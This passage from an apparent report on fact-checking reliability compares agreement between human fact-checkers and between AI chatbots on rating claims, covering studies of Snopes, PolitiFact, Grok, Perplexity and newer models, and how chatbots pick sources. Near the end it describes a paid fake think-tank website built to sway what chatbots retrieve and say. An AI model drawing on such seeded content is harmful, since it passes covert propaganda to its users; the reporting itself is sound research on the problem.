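The largest comparison also reported the most agreement. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Software matched claims with similar wording and found a PolitiFact counterpart for 749 of Snopes's claims. The researchers found only one real contradiction among these pairs.

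The ratings were identical for 521 of the 749 pairs (69.6 percent). The researchers read the other 228 and sorted them by why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has ratings that PolitiFact lacks, such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire | 98 |
| The two outlets focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but differed in the key fact | 57 |
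| One outlet checked earlier and found the claim Unproven, and the other later rated it False | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Most of the 98 pairs in the top row don't reflect real disagreement. One site can rate a photograph with the wrong caption Miscaptioned and the other can rate it False, even when they agree about the photograph.

Fact-checkers sometimes rate a claim differently because they focus on different parts of it. When a viral claim said members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay rise, Snopes rated it False because congressional salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact agreed about the salaries but rated it Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. One-grade differences like this lowered Lim's figures, but Lee and colleagues class this one as minor and don't count it as a contradiction.

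The 57 unlike claims are matching errors. In one pair, Snopes rated as True the claim that five people died in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and PolitiFact rated as False the claim that only one person died that day. The outlets agreed even though their ratings differed, because "only one" is wrong if the number was five.

The single contradiction came from a 2014 newspaper column by Ben Carson, later a member of Trump's cabinet. Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. The claim circulating online was that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact pointed out that "anyone" could include any American and rated it Mostly False. As with Obama's claim about jobs, both checkers worked from the same words but disagreed about what they meant.

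PolitiFact and Snopes gave identical ratings in 521 of 749 cases, but the researchers counted only one contradiction because they excused each difference they could explain. Some of the explanations show that the outlets didn't disagree, as with the mismatched claims about the riot. Others only describe why the outlets disagreed, as with the pay rise. A number nearer 70 percent is therefore a better estimate of how often the two will give a claim the same grade. The one-in-749 figure is more reassuring about whether one will say "true" when the other says "false."

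The matching errors also affect the 521 pairs that agreed, which nobody checked by hand. When the researchers tested their software on claims that Lim had matched by hand, about a quarter of its matches were wrong. Among the pairs with different ratings, the same proportion, 57 of 228, were wrong. If that proportion also holds for the 521, about 130 of those agreements are between verdicts on different claims. These errors would be easy to miss, because most fact-checks end in False, and two unrelated false claims get the same rating. Removing the bad matches only from the 228 would raise agreement to 75 percent, but removing them from both groups would leave it at about 70 percent.

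### Three professionals and the same 207 articles

These researchers all had to rely on what two outlets had already published. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) instead hired three professional fact-checkers to rate the same articles separately. Facebook supplied the articles, using software that favoured those that dealt with civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or were spreading widely. The team removed articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence and drew 207 at random from the rest.

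The three fact-checkers had logged more than 2,000 hours of fact-checking between them. They read each article, identified its central claim, researched it for up to half an hour and labelled it True, Misleading, False or Not sure. They also rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and reliability, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score. After a trial on 20 articles, with feedback and discussion, they worked on the rest without talking to each other.

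All three fact-checkers chose the same label for 49.3 percent of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42 percent, and each chose a different label for the remaining 8.7 percent. These figures imply that two fact-checkers agreed about 63 percent of the time on average, compared with about 41 percent expected by chance. A version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.38, which Allen and colleagues describe as only "fair" agreement. The correlation between the fact-checkers' averaged scores was 0.62 overall, 0.69 for the 98 articles that were not about politics, and 0.56 for the 109 that were.

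The freelancers' disagreement doesn't seem to come mainly from having only half an hour and no editor. Allen and colleagues also had four experienced journalists, who had just completed a prestigious fellowship, rate the same articles, and the average correlation among them was 0.67, only slightly higher than among the freelancers. When the researchers discussed the trial articles with the freelancers, they found reasoned differences of judgment and no sign of carelessness.

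The task probably made agreement harder than it is at a fact-checking outlet. Each checker had to decide what an article's central claim was, so two of them could label the same article differently because they had tested different sentences. The line between Misleading and False is also vague, like the one between two and three Pinocchios. PolitiFact's editors, by contrast, discuss a single draft that already includes the reporter's recommended rating. Allen's results show how much professionals differ before they share a draft or discuss it.

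### Why the studies seem to conflict

| Study | What the checkers rated | What counted as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazeen | 44 claims in campaign ads | Both found some fault, or both found none | 89% |
| Lim (2017 draft) | About 70 candidates' statements | Same rating on a shared scale, corrected for chance | Kappa 0.52 |
| Markowitz and colleagues | 109 statements by Trump | Similar severity | Correlation 0.45 |
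| Lee and colleagues | 749 matched claims | Identical rating | 69.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | The same 749 | No unexplained contradiction | 99.9% |
| Allen and colleagues | 207 articles | Same label from all three checkers | 49.3%, kappa 0.38 |

Much of the variation in this table comes from how agreement was counted, and even the same ads can support different conclusions depending on the rule. Allen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.66 between PolitiFact and FactCheck.org from Amazeen's later article on the 2008 campaign, which kept degrees of inaccuracy separate. That is close to what they found among the professional fact-checkers in their own study, although Amazeen's work is usually summarized as showing that fact-checkers almost always agree.

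The selection of claims is another part of the explanation. A study of published verdicts includes a claim only if editors at two outlets both thought it worth an article. Editors prefer claims that look wrong, so the overlap is full of popular, obvious falsehoods, on which everyone agrees. Claims that one outlet skipped because they were too murky are left out. Allen's sample is not neutral either, because Facebook's software also favoured dubious articles, but fact-checkers could not drop an article from it for being hard to rate.

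Published verdicts are also not always independent. In April 2021 Snopes looked into a rumour that the rapper DMX had taken a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, and rated it Unproven. Three days later PolitiFact rated the same rumour False, in an article that cited Snopes's check. PolitiFact reached its own verdict in that case, but its checklist recommends consulting other outlets' work. This is sensible because it saves time and catches mistakes, but it also means that two matching verdicts may rest on one piece of research. Lee and colleagues did not count how often this happened, so nobody knows how much of the 69.6 percent comes from it. Allen's professionals could not see each other's ratings, but they could search the web and may have found the same published fact-checks.

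Together, the studies indicate that two professional fact-checkers will seldom call the same claim true and false, but will often differ by one grade on a rating scale. The more a claim depends on context or on what the speaker meant, the more they differ. Most contested claims are of this kind, so reliable verdicts on them are hard to reach.

### What disagreement reveals about error

Agreement among fact-checkers doesn't prove that they are accurate, because, as Uscinski objected, checkers with the same politics would also agree. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of two incompatible verdicts on the same claim must be wrong.

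If each of the 207 articles in Allen's data had exactly one correct label, at least 123 of the checkers' 621 labels, or about one in five, were wrong. At least one label was wrong where two checkers agreed and one dissented, and at least two were wrong where all three differed. The true number could be much higher, since all three checkers may have been wrong on some of the articles where they agreed.

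The supposition is doubtful, because an article with an accurate story under a slanted headline may have no single correct label. In that case, some of the 123 are reasonable readings of an ambiguous text. That would reflect better on the checkers, but it would do little to help anyone who has to act on the label. Allen and colleagues warn against certifying an article on the word of one fact-checker. They raise the same concern about training software on a single checker's ratings as if they were the truth, which they say is common practice.

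Their results can also be used to judge other systems. A program that matched one of the three professionals on 63 percent of the articles would have done as well as that professional's own colleagues. If it had matched on 90 percent, it would have learned that person's habits along with the facts. The professionals who tested Grok for Renault and colleagues also disagreed with each other at times.

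In Facebook's programme, a "false" rating from one partner could reduce a post's audience. Allen's team distrusts single verdicts of this kind. On 105 of the 207 articles that Facebook supplied, the label would have depended on which of the three professionals checked the article.

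## How often AI systems agree with fact-checkers and with one another

Researchers usually test an AI fact-checker by giving it claims that professionals have already rated and counting how often it returns the same rating. As in the comparisons of PolitiFact with Snopes, a mismatch doesn't show which rating was wrong.

### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's archive

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek released the models between July 2024 and March 2025, so they are well behind today's. Each model received a claim, the name of whoever made it and definitions of PolitiFact's six ratings, and had to pick a rating or answer "not enough information".

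Some models answered from memory and others could search the web. A few were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a further condition, called curated context, a program searched a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the model the ones closest to the claim.

The main score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1. For each of the six ratings, it combines the proportion of PolitiFact's uses of that rating that the model matched with the proportion of the model's uses that matched PolitiFact's. It then averages the six results equally, so a model can't score well by answering False most of the time. The table gives this score for six of the models, with the share of exact matches in brackets. OpenAI's search versions date from March 2025.

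| Model | Released | Memory alone | Web search | Six PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0.26 (27%) | 0.76 (77%) | 0.90 (86%) |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.23 (27%) | 0.57 (61%) | 0.89 (86%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 0.32 (32%) | 0.27 (29%) | 0.88 (84%) |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 0.38 (42%) | – | 0.91 (87%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | January 2025 | 0.31 (31%) | – | 0.89 (85%) |
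| Llama 3.2 3B | September 2024 | 0.14 (20%) | – | 0.38 (41%) |

The models did badly when they answered from memory. PolitiFact had rated 1,931 of the claims False, so a program that always answered False would have matched 31 percent of the ratings. Eight of the nine models without reasoning or search matched fewer. Reasoning raised the score by only 0.06 on average. But the test was harder than a fact-checker's job because the prompt left out the date of the claim. For example, nobody could rate Obama's statement about 22 months of job growth without knowing which 22 months he meant.

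Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal, partly because it could lead them to the fact-check itself. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was judging in 46 percent of its answers. Google's models hardly ever linked to a source and scored slightly lower with search than without.

The PolitiFact summaries raised scores by 233 percent on average, a figure that is large mainly because the starting scores were so low. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* concludes that better evidence matters more than smarter models. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the six provided in 98 percent of cases. A model only had to find the matching summary and copy the rating. A test of judgment would have removed the verdicts and kept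 the evidence. The result is still useful to an outlet that wants software to recognise repeated claims.

GPT-4o with both web search and summaries did best, matching 92 percent of PolitiFact's ratings. Most of its misses were on claims that PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire. It gave only 64 percent of these the same rating and apparently called most of the others False, the neighbouring grade.

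The models were free to withhold judgment, as Kessler was at the Post, but they seldom used "not enough information", even when the database search had failed to find the right article.

### The ceiling on matching one outlet

Snopes gave the same rating as PolitiFact on about 70 percent of matched claims. An AI system that worked as carefully as Snopes, without seeing PolitiFact's articles, would probably score about 70 percent on a test like this one.

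Suppose every claim has one correct rating, and PolitiFact and an AI system each find it 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. Both will be right on 64 percent of claims (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). They will sometimes choose the same wrong rating, so they will match on 64 to 68 percent of claims. A flawless system would match on only 80 percent, because the test would count it as wrong wherever PolitiFact had made a mistake, while a system that copied every PolitiFact rating, including the mistakes, would match on 100 percent.

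A rising score may well mean better work up to the ceiling, but not beyond it. GPT-4o with web search scored 77 percent, which is higher than Snopes's figure, but it would be odd to conclude that a chatbot from early 2025 checked facts better than Snopes did.

The number of possible ratings also affects accuracy scores, as it affected agreement in the comparisons between outlets. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-3 was nearly 70 percent accurate when it only had to label claims checked by PolitiFact as true or false. On the six-point scale, its accuracy ranged from 10 percent on True claims to 47 percent on Mostly True ones.

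A fairer test compares the AI system with several professionals, as Allen's data would allow.

### Grok and Perplexity beside professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues compared Grok and Perplexity, two bots that people tag on X, with professionals they hired to rate a sample of posts the bots had already checked in 2025. The result changed considerably between versions of their working paper. The later version has a new title and two more authors. Its figures come from *Fact-check?*, which cites it.

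| Version | Posts | Grok and a fact-checker agreed | Two fact-checkers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In February Perplexity's agreement rate was 57.7 percent, and both bots agreed with the professionals significantly less often than the professionals agreed with each other. By September the sample had nearly doubled, and the gap between Grok's agreement with the professionals and their agreement with each other had shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4. More than half of that change came from the professionals agreeing with each other less often on the larger sample. With 188 posts, a gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance.

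Some of Grok's gain may also come from a change in what the researchers tested. The February figure is for the bot that replies on X, while the later one is for Grok 3, a model that xAI released in February 2025. The versions of Grok that programmers use directly had already done better than the bot in February and had not differed significantly from the professionals.

By the newer figures, Grok agrees with a professional fact-checker about as often as two professionals agree with each other. That is a modest achievement, since there were only three possible ratings (true, false and uncertain) and the professionals agreed on just 59 percent of posts. The percentages also don't separate disagreements between "uncertain" and "false" from the much worse ones between "true" and "false".

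Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. On another 13.6 percent, one answered true and the other false. Republicans tend to ask Grok and Democrats tend to ask Perplexity, so people from different parties who check the same post may get opposite answers. But both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people had been in earlier studies.

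In Wack and Warren's check, the two systems agreed much more often, about four times in five, but that figure excludes posts that either system rated mixed.

### Five newer models on the same claims

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested five more recent systems in July 2026, each the latest public version at the time: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. The fact-checking platform Lenz and its academic partners gave all five the same 1,000 claims, which users had submitted to Lenz since May. Lenz first rewrote each claim in neutral language. The models could search the web and had to choose one of five grades from True to False, with no option to decline.

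All five models chose the same grade on 37 percent of the 997 claims with usable answers. On another 40 percent, their answers differed by at most one grade, and on the remaining 23 percent, at least two models differed by two or more grades. On 34 claims (3 percent), at least one model chose True and another chose False.

Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 49 percent (Gemini and Sonar) to 76 percent (Gemini and Grok) and averaged 63 percent. The three professionals in Allen's study also averaged about 63 percent, though they rated different claims and used different labels. Like human fact-checkers, the models disagreed mostly in the middle of the scale. All five gave the same grade about half the time when at least three chose True or False, but at most about one time in ten when the majority grade was Mostly True, Mixed or Mostly False.

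If each claim had one correct grade, at least 1,130 of the 4,985 answers (23 percent) were wrong, even if the most common grade was always right. The same calculation gives a minimum of about one in five for Allen's professionals. The comparison slightly favors the professionals, because fewer of them rated each claim and this minimum tends to rise with the number of raters.

A single model's stated confidence was little help, because the models rated their confidence 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76 percent of answers, and Gemini did so on 96 percent of claims. The five models' scores were more useful together. The models differed by two or more grades on only 3 percent of the 451 claims where all five gave a confidence of 9 or 10, but on 54 percent of the claims where at least one gave 6 or lower.

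Serious disagreement, meaning grades two or more apart, was most common on health claims (30 percent) and least common on history claims (13 percent). The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which model was right. Lenz also has some interest in showing that a single chatbot is not enough. The researchers substituted Claude Opus 4.8 on the 145 claims that Claude Fable 5 failed to answer, so the results for "Fable 5" come partly from Opus 4.8.

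### Repeats, wordings and languages

A PolitiFact verdict stays the same unless it is corrected, but an AI system composes a new answer each time it is asked. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested how much these answers vary on 84 false health claims that cite real studies but misrepresent them. They ran GPT-5 (2025), Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) and Qwen3-32B (2025) three times on each claim, giving them either the full study or selected passages.

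With detailed instructions, Claude's verdict on each claim was the same in all three runs, so asking it again would not have revealed its errors. Its best result was 44.6 percent correct, and the remaining verdicts were wrong or undecided.

The instructions mattered more than the repetition. Given the full study both times, GPT-5 rejected 32.5 percent of a set of false claims with a short prompt and 74.6 percent of the same claims with a detailed one. Since every claim in the test was false, a model that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the detailed prompt making the model more suspicious of any claim. Still, most people ask a chatbot something closer to "is this true?" than to a page of fact-checking instructions.

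An AI system can also reach the correct verdict for different reasons from the experts'. GPT-5 rejected claims on the same grounds as the scientific reviewers in only 32.1 percent of cases, compared with 15.5 percent for Qwen and 8.3 percent for Claude. The models may still have reasoned well, because a bad claim can have several flaws. After checking GPT-5's arguments against the studies, Ghafoor and colleagues accepted 81.6 percent of them as either matching the reviewers' or independently valid. But the same three models judged whether an argument justified the verdict.

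Grok's public replies give a rough idea of how often its answers flip in ordinary use. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok gave 23,572 true-or-false answers about 19,042 posts, so at most 4,530 posts received more than one answer. Grok told one person "true" and another "false" on 233 of those posts, or at least one in twenty. Some of these reversals may be proper corrections, if new evidence appeared between the questions. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) also found inconsistent answers during the first days of that war in June 2025.

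Rewording a question can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Overall accuracy barely changed, but in the worst cases a model was right under one wording and wrong under another on as many as 23 percent of questions. This inconsistency doesn't show up in an accuracy score because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones, and the person asking sees the answer to only one wording. These questions had settled answers, and models are probably no more consistent on contested claims.

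The accuracy of AI systems also varies by language. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave models evidence on 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian, then corrupted that evidence. With misleading edits, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, fell from 80 to about 17 percent in English. The losses were worse in languages with less training text. Machine-translating Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much, but not all, of the gap. The same system may therefore judge the same claim less reliably in Romanian than in English.

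### Correlated errors

One way to make up for unreliable single answers is to ask one system several times, or ask several systems, and take the majority verdict. PolitiFact's panels of editors work on a similar principle. A majority vote helps less when the checkers make the same mistakes.

Suppose that three checkers are each right on 80 percent of true-or-false claims, and that their errors are independent, so that one checker's mistake makes another's no more likely. Then:

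all three right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

exactly two right: 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384

majority right: 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three checkers are each right 80 percent of the time and judge independently, their majority verdict is right 89.6 percent of the time. The majority is right only 80 percent of the time if all three are the same model and it always repeats its answer. Accuracy would fall between these figures if three systems shared an answer on half of the claims, perhaps because they all read the same article, and worked independently on the rest.

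| Relation between the three checkers | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Shared answer on half of the claims | 84.8% | 76% | 86.3% |
| Always the same answer | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The last column matters most to someone reading the verdicts. Three independent checkers who agree are almost certainly right, but checkers who copy each other agree far more often, and their agreement is no better evidence than one checker's verdict. Someone who sees only that three systems gave the same verdict can't tell whether they reached it independently.

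Claude's results on the health claims are an example of the bottom row, because all three runs gave the same answers and a vote among them could not correct any errors. Varying the question helps a little more. Faghih and colleagues found that a model could recover some of its lost accuracy by paraphrasing the question and using its answers to the different versions. This works only when the model's mistake depends on the wording. A model that has learned something false will usually repeat it however the user asks.

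Answers from different companies' models are more independent than repeated answers from one model, but far from fully independent. Since February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro (both 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), ChatGPT 5 (2025) and Grok 4 (2025) about the claims it is checking, just before it publishes its own article and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months but did not report how many questions it asked, so the trial gives no error rate.

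It does show which systems made mistakes on the same claims. Before publication, at least one system erred on 33 of the claims. On six of them, three or more of the five systems gave the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have been wrong too. Four accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, and four said a video of a London march in September 2025 showed a different march in May 2026. On most of the other claims only one or two systems erred, and the rest would probably have outvoted them. Sometimes several systems gave different wrong answers, none of which would have won a majority. For example, Grok called an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro said it showed the back of a bus and ChatGPT said it showed a car boot sale.

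OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the versions for programmers, not the ones most people use. Google added that some of the models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Full Fact's articles may have been online by then. In the charity's own retests, several systems corrected themselves, often citing its fact-checks. Those corrections are welcome, but they make the systems less independent of each other and of Full Fact.

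Human fact-checkers share sources too, as when PolitiFact cited Snopes on DMX's vaccination. AI systems probably do so more, because they rely on search results. The two OpenAI search models that DeVerna and colleagues tested cited the same ten sources most often, with PolitiFact first.

*Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) tested five freely downloadable models from 2024 on the same political claims from PolitiFact, using evidence from different sources. The models matched PolitiFact's ratings on 37.5 to 40.2 percent of the claims when the evidence came from Google, and on 21.0 to 24.3 percent when it came from Wikipedia. Changing the source made several times more difference than changing the model, though similar scores don't prove that the models made identical mistakes. Anyone who wants a second opinion from an AI system may do better to change the evidence it uses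 than to ask a different company's chatbot the same question.

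## Where the evidence for a verdict comes from

Fact-checkers spend much of their time searching, but when a search fails they can call a source such as a ministry and get evidence that was not online. Chatbots answer from what a model learned in training and from pages that a search finds when someone asks, so they depend on other people having published the facts first.

Full Fact needed more than one kind of evidence to check a picture that supposedly showed masked men with axes at a Birmingham hospital after a stabbing. It found that someone had made or edited the picture with Google's AI tools, something software can detect. It also reported a police statement that there had been "no disorder" at the city's hospitals. Software could not have supplied that evidence if the police had said nothing.

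Fact-checkers and chatbots both show their sources, but a chatbot's links are a weaker guarantee that the sources support its claims. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had no support in the cited pages, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were made up. Google replied that an overview sometimes combines several pages.

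### One rumour, checked two ways

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a rumour spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability and tracks false claims, investigated the rumour and how chatbots responded to it. The table compares how NewsGuard and the chatbots handled the rumour. The right-hand column describes how chatbots with web search generally work.

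| Step | A reporter | A chatbot with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Pin down the claim | Decides what would make it true: a military plane, sent by China, going to Iran | Turns the user's question into search terms |
| Find evidence | Traces the press reports to particular planes and their operator, the cargo airline Cargolux | Collects pages that match the terms, many of which repeat the rumour |
| Test the evidence | Asks Cargolux, which calls the story "completely unfounded", and looks for flight records | Compares the pages with each other |
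| Reach a verdict | False, because the reports rest on a mistake about the planes | True, because several well-known outlets agree |

NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the rumour as fact, and explained that chatbots' answers usually reflect what is most widespread online. But news outlets had made the mistake first, including The Telegraph in Britain, which NewsGuard scores at 75 out of 100 for reliability, and News.com.au in Australia, which it scores at 100. A chatbot that read only highly rated sites would still have found the rumour.

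Cargolux's denial was on the record, so the evidence existed. The chatbots needed to give more weight to one statement from the company that flew the planes than to many articles by people who hadn't asked the company.

### Before anyone reliable has written anything

In the first days of a war, there may not yet be a denial of a claim to find. X made Grok free for all its users in March 2025, and three months later many of them used it to follow the war between Israel and Iran. Between June 12 and 15, Grok published about 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) used a language model to identify the posts about the war and found nearly 130,000. Almost half of those dealt with whether something was true, such as whether a video was fake or years old.

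One AI-generated video showed a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, and reached 6.8 million views. The person who posted it dared others to check it with Grok. They asked 353 times and got 312 replies, some of them contradictory even though they were posted within the same minute. In 31 percent of its replies before a community note appeared under the post, Grok confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. In others, it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, sometimes citing lettering that wasn't in the video.

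Grok began citing the community note within a minute of the note's first recorded appearance, and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic. Its answers improved, though it still sometimes treated the video as real.

The 130,000 posts show how much people used Grok, but DFRLab did not grade them all, and the 31 percent comes from a single video. In another DFRLab example, Grok accepted an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv partly because CBS News, Newsweek and CNN were reporting Iranian strikes. The reports were true but contained nothing about where the video came from. Searches often turn up this kind of evidence early in a crisis, when there are many reports about the event and none about the footage.

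Human volunteers are slow in a crisis too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation, looked at popular false claims about the US hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10 percent of the sampled claims received a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear.

The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, shows the difference a fast local source can make. ASL19 runs Factnameh, the only Persian-language signatory of the International Fact-Checking Network, and ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counts the replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh. Grok did so in three replies on the day before the attack, 147 on the first day of the war and 214 on the second. By the ceasefire on April 8, it had done so in 560 replies,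 in 17 languages.

Many of these replies concerned a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where a missile killed 160 children and five staff on the first day. Some posts claimed that videos of the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh started checking the footage within hours and traced key videos to the school. Grok then repeated this finding to users who asked, most of whom had probably never heard of Factnameh.

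ASL19 counted only replies that named its own outlet, so its figures don't measure how often Grok was right about the war. ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material. Full Fact (2026) recorded errors about the same war. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and Grok and ChatGPT mistook a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv.

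A chatbot can say that it has no good evidence. In June 2025 a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The person who posted it had made the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab read more than 170 of Grok's replies about the post and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

Chatbots in general had become less likely to decline questions. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading systems declined to answer 31 percent of its questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted web search. The share of responses that repeated the falsehood rose from 18 to 35 percent, which accounts for slightly more than half of the increase in answers. If the remaining answers were all correct, the share of correct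 responses rose from 51 to 65 percent.

### Sources that suit a chatbot

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, chatbots relied on The Ballot Brief, a website with a staff of one, among other sources of election information. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation that found the same errors on the site and in chatbots' answers. The site's owner wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The pages happened to be easy for AI systems to use, and they contained citations. Chua, a journalist at the Tow-Knight Center, thinks the systems were responding to this structure and not to any sign that the site was reliable.

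ChatGPT cited the site much less after the Post raised the matter, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it less after the article ran, but Anthropic's systems cited it more. Chua doesn't say how many answers were wrong, so the case is better evidence of how AI systems choose sources than of how many voters the site misled. The site reached a large audience without anyone at the AI companies deciding that it should, and they looked into it only after a newspaper prompted them to.

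Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Ninety percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 percent contained at least one factual error.

Some people build websites to influence what chatbots say. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published a hundred reports, more than half a million words, in nine days. Seventy-three of the reports appeared within two days, and none had a named author. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The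 aim was to make chatbots argue Israel's case, but the spending and word count don't show whether it worked.

Chua quotes a researcher who said that the "attack surface" had "moved upstream". Propagandists used to need a channel that people trusted. Now they can reach a chatbot's users through a page the chatbot retrieves, and those users may never see where the information came from.

In some languages, governments publish much of the text that an AI system can retrieve. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembles 118 million articles from state media, found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur. AI systems' answers to the same question differed more between languages when the systems retrieved articles that governments had written for foreign readers. A person who asks in English may therefore get a different account from one who asks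 in Uyghur.

Chua doubts that anyone could keep a list of approved sites up to date, and asks who would decide, for instance, which source is most authoritative in Kathmandu. Chua instead proposes writing down how a careful fact-checker vets a site and having an AI system follow the steps. The system would look up when the site opened, who works there, who links to it and how it corrects mistakes, and it would leave a record that people could inspect. This would probably have flagged The Ballot Brief, but it would not have stopped the rumour about the cargo plane, which came from established newspapers.

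### Chatbots against search engines

People who distrust a chatbot usually turn to a search engine, which finds many of the same pages. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard compared the two. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was a neutral question about whether the event had happened. The other assumed that it had, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a historic site that Russia had shelled.

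They put the 30 questions to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and to four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). A chatbot's answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers did all three. Every chatbot rejected the premise about the monastery.

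NPR counted only complete failures when it compared chatbots with search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* that the chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7 percent). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15 percent), where every relevant link repeated it uncritically.

The comparison favored the search engines in one way, because a page passed if it had a single sound link among the false ones, and a reader might never click that link. But one of the four engines was Yandex, which is Russian, and it may have raised the failure rate because some of the stories were Russian propaganda. All 300 results also come from 15 stories, so a single story could have affected many of them.

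NPR found that the chatbots mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as those sites appeared among the search links. This suggests the chatbots did better by judging the pages rather than finding better ones. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. Poor sources still did some harm, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

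Some answers that NPR classed as muddled could easily have misled a hurried reader. In one, Meta AI said the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had published no such report. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

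AI summaries on search pages did worse than either chatbots or ordinary links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context. The test covered only English questions and six American chatbots, so it doesn't show that chatbots in general resist propaganda. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53 percent of the time.

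### The same chatbots, asked earlier

Full Fact's trial looks much worse for AI systems than NPR's test, but it asked about different things at a different time.

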